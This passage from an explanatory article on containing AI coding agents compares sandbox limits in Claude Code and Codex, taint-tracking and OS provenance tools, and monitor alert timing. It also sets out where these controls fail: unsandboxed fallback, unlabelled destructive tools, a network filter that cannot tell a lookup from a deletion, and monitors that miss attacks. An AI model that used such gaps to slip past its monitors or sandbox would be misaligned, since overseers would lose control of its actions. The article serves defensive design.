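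Kekatos and colleagues also measured when the monitor raised alerts. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, it raised an alert before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, the alert came only at that call, which would be soon enough only if the monitor could block the call. In the remaining 29.9%, the monitor raised no alert.

### Limiting effects instead of commands

A sandbox avoids much of this work because it applies one limit to every command and every program the command starts. If `reports` is outside the folders that the agent may write to, the sandbox blocks both the direct write and the move from `drafts`, without having to check whether the two are equivalent.

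As of May 2026, the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, and OpenAI's documentation for Codex described the following limits.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files, by default | The current directory and its subdirectories | The workspace, except protected folders such as `.git` |
| Network access for commands | Approved domains only | Off by default; rules can restrict it to certain domains |
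| Programs that a command starts | Same limits | Same limits |
| Actions outside these limits | The agent's own file tools, and control of the screen | Calls to connected apps |

Other controls handle the actions in the last row. Claude Code applies its permission rules to its file tools, and Codex asks for approval before any app call that the tool's developer has labelled destructive. If a tool that deletes customers has no such label, Codex may not ask.

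If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, though an administrator can make this an error instead. If the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude may ask to run it outside the sandbox, which normally requires the user's permission. An administrator can turn this option off too.

Ordinary sandbox limits don't depend on what the agent has done. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, and a command that has just read a confidential file can still contact every approved domain. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design. A person marks certain files as "no network". A program can read such a file, but it then loses network access, as does any program it starts. Files it writes carry the same mark, so any program that reads them also loses network access. Moving or renaming a file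 doesn't remove the mark. The order and number of steps between reading the data and trying to send it therefore make no difference, as long as each step is a kind ContractWarden tracks.

Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and the system passed all 570 runs. They wrote the tests for the paths they had implemented, so the result shows that the design works as intended, but not that it covers every path. The system slowed programs that constantly open files by 12% to 13% on a virtual machine and by 36% to 62% on a faster physical one. It also blocks some harmless work, because a program that has read one marked file stays offline even if the data it would send is unrelated.

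### Records from the operating system

Where a sandbox would be too coarse, a system-level record can at least show afterwards which steps belonged together. AgentSight, the earlier tool from Zheng and colleagues, links a model's response to later operations if the agent's own processes perform them, if they follow within a fraction of a second, or if they contain the same file names or addresses. It slowed agents by 2.9% on average. *AgentLoupe* replaces this matching with labels. It assigns a number to each new user prompt and passes that number to the programs the agent starts, the files they write, and any program that later opens those files. An auditor could then find both steps of the longer route to the report under one number, even if the agent moved the file the next day.

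AgentLoupe slowed three typical tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues tested its links on only two cases and acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it connects unrelated events or misses real connections. *Agent-Warden* (2026) similarly records which files each of an agent's processes used, and it does this in the core of the operating system.

### What limits on effects miss

A sandbox that limits network addresses can still let a harmful request through, because a lookup of customer 4711 and a deletion can go to the same address. Claude Code's network filter doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't tell the two requests apart. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains can let data leak out, and suggests that users who need stronger protection use a custom filter that decrypts traffic. Such a filter could read the request to delete the customer, but it would have to recognize equivalent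 requests, which the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary.

The effects of a remote service also occur outside the sandbox. If an API request to delete a customer also cancels a subscription, only the service can log the cancellation or require a separate approval for it.

A monitor can act too late even on the agent's own machine. ActPlane can "block" an operation before it happens or "kill" the responsible program afterward. Killing the program afterward is acceptable for a commit, which a developer can undo, but not for deleting the only copy of a file. ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the agent if the result breaks a rule, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, this doesn't undo what the tool has already done, such as sending an email.
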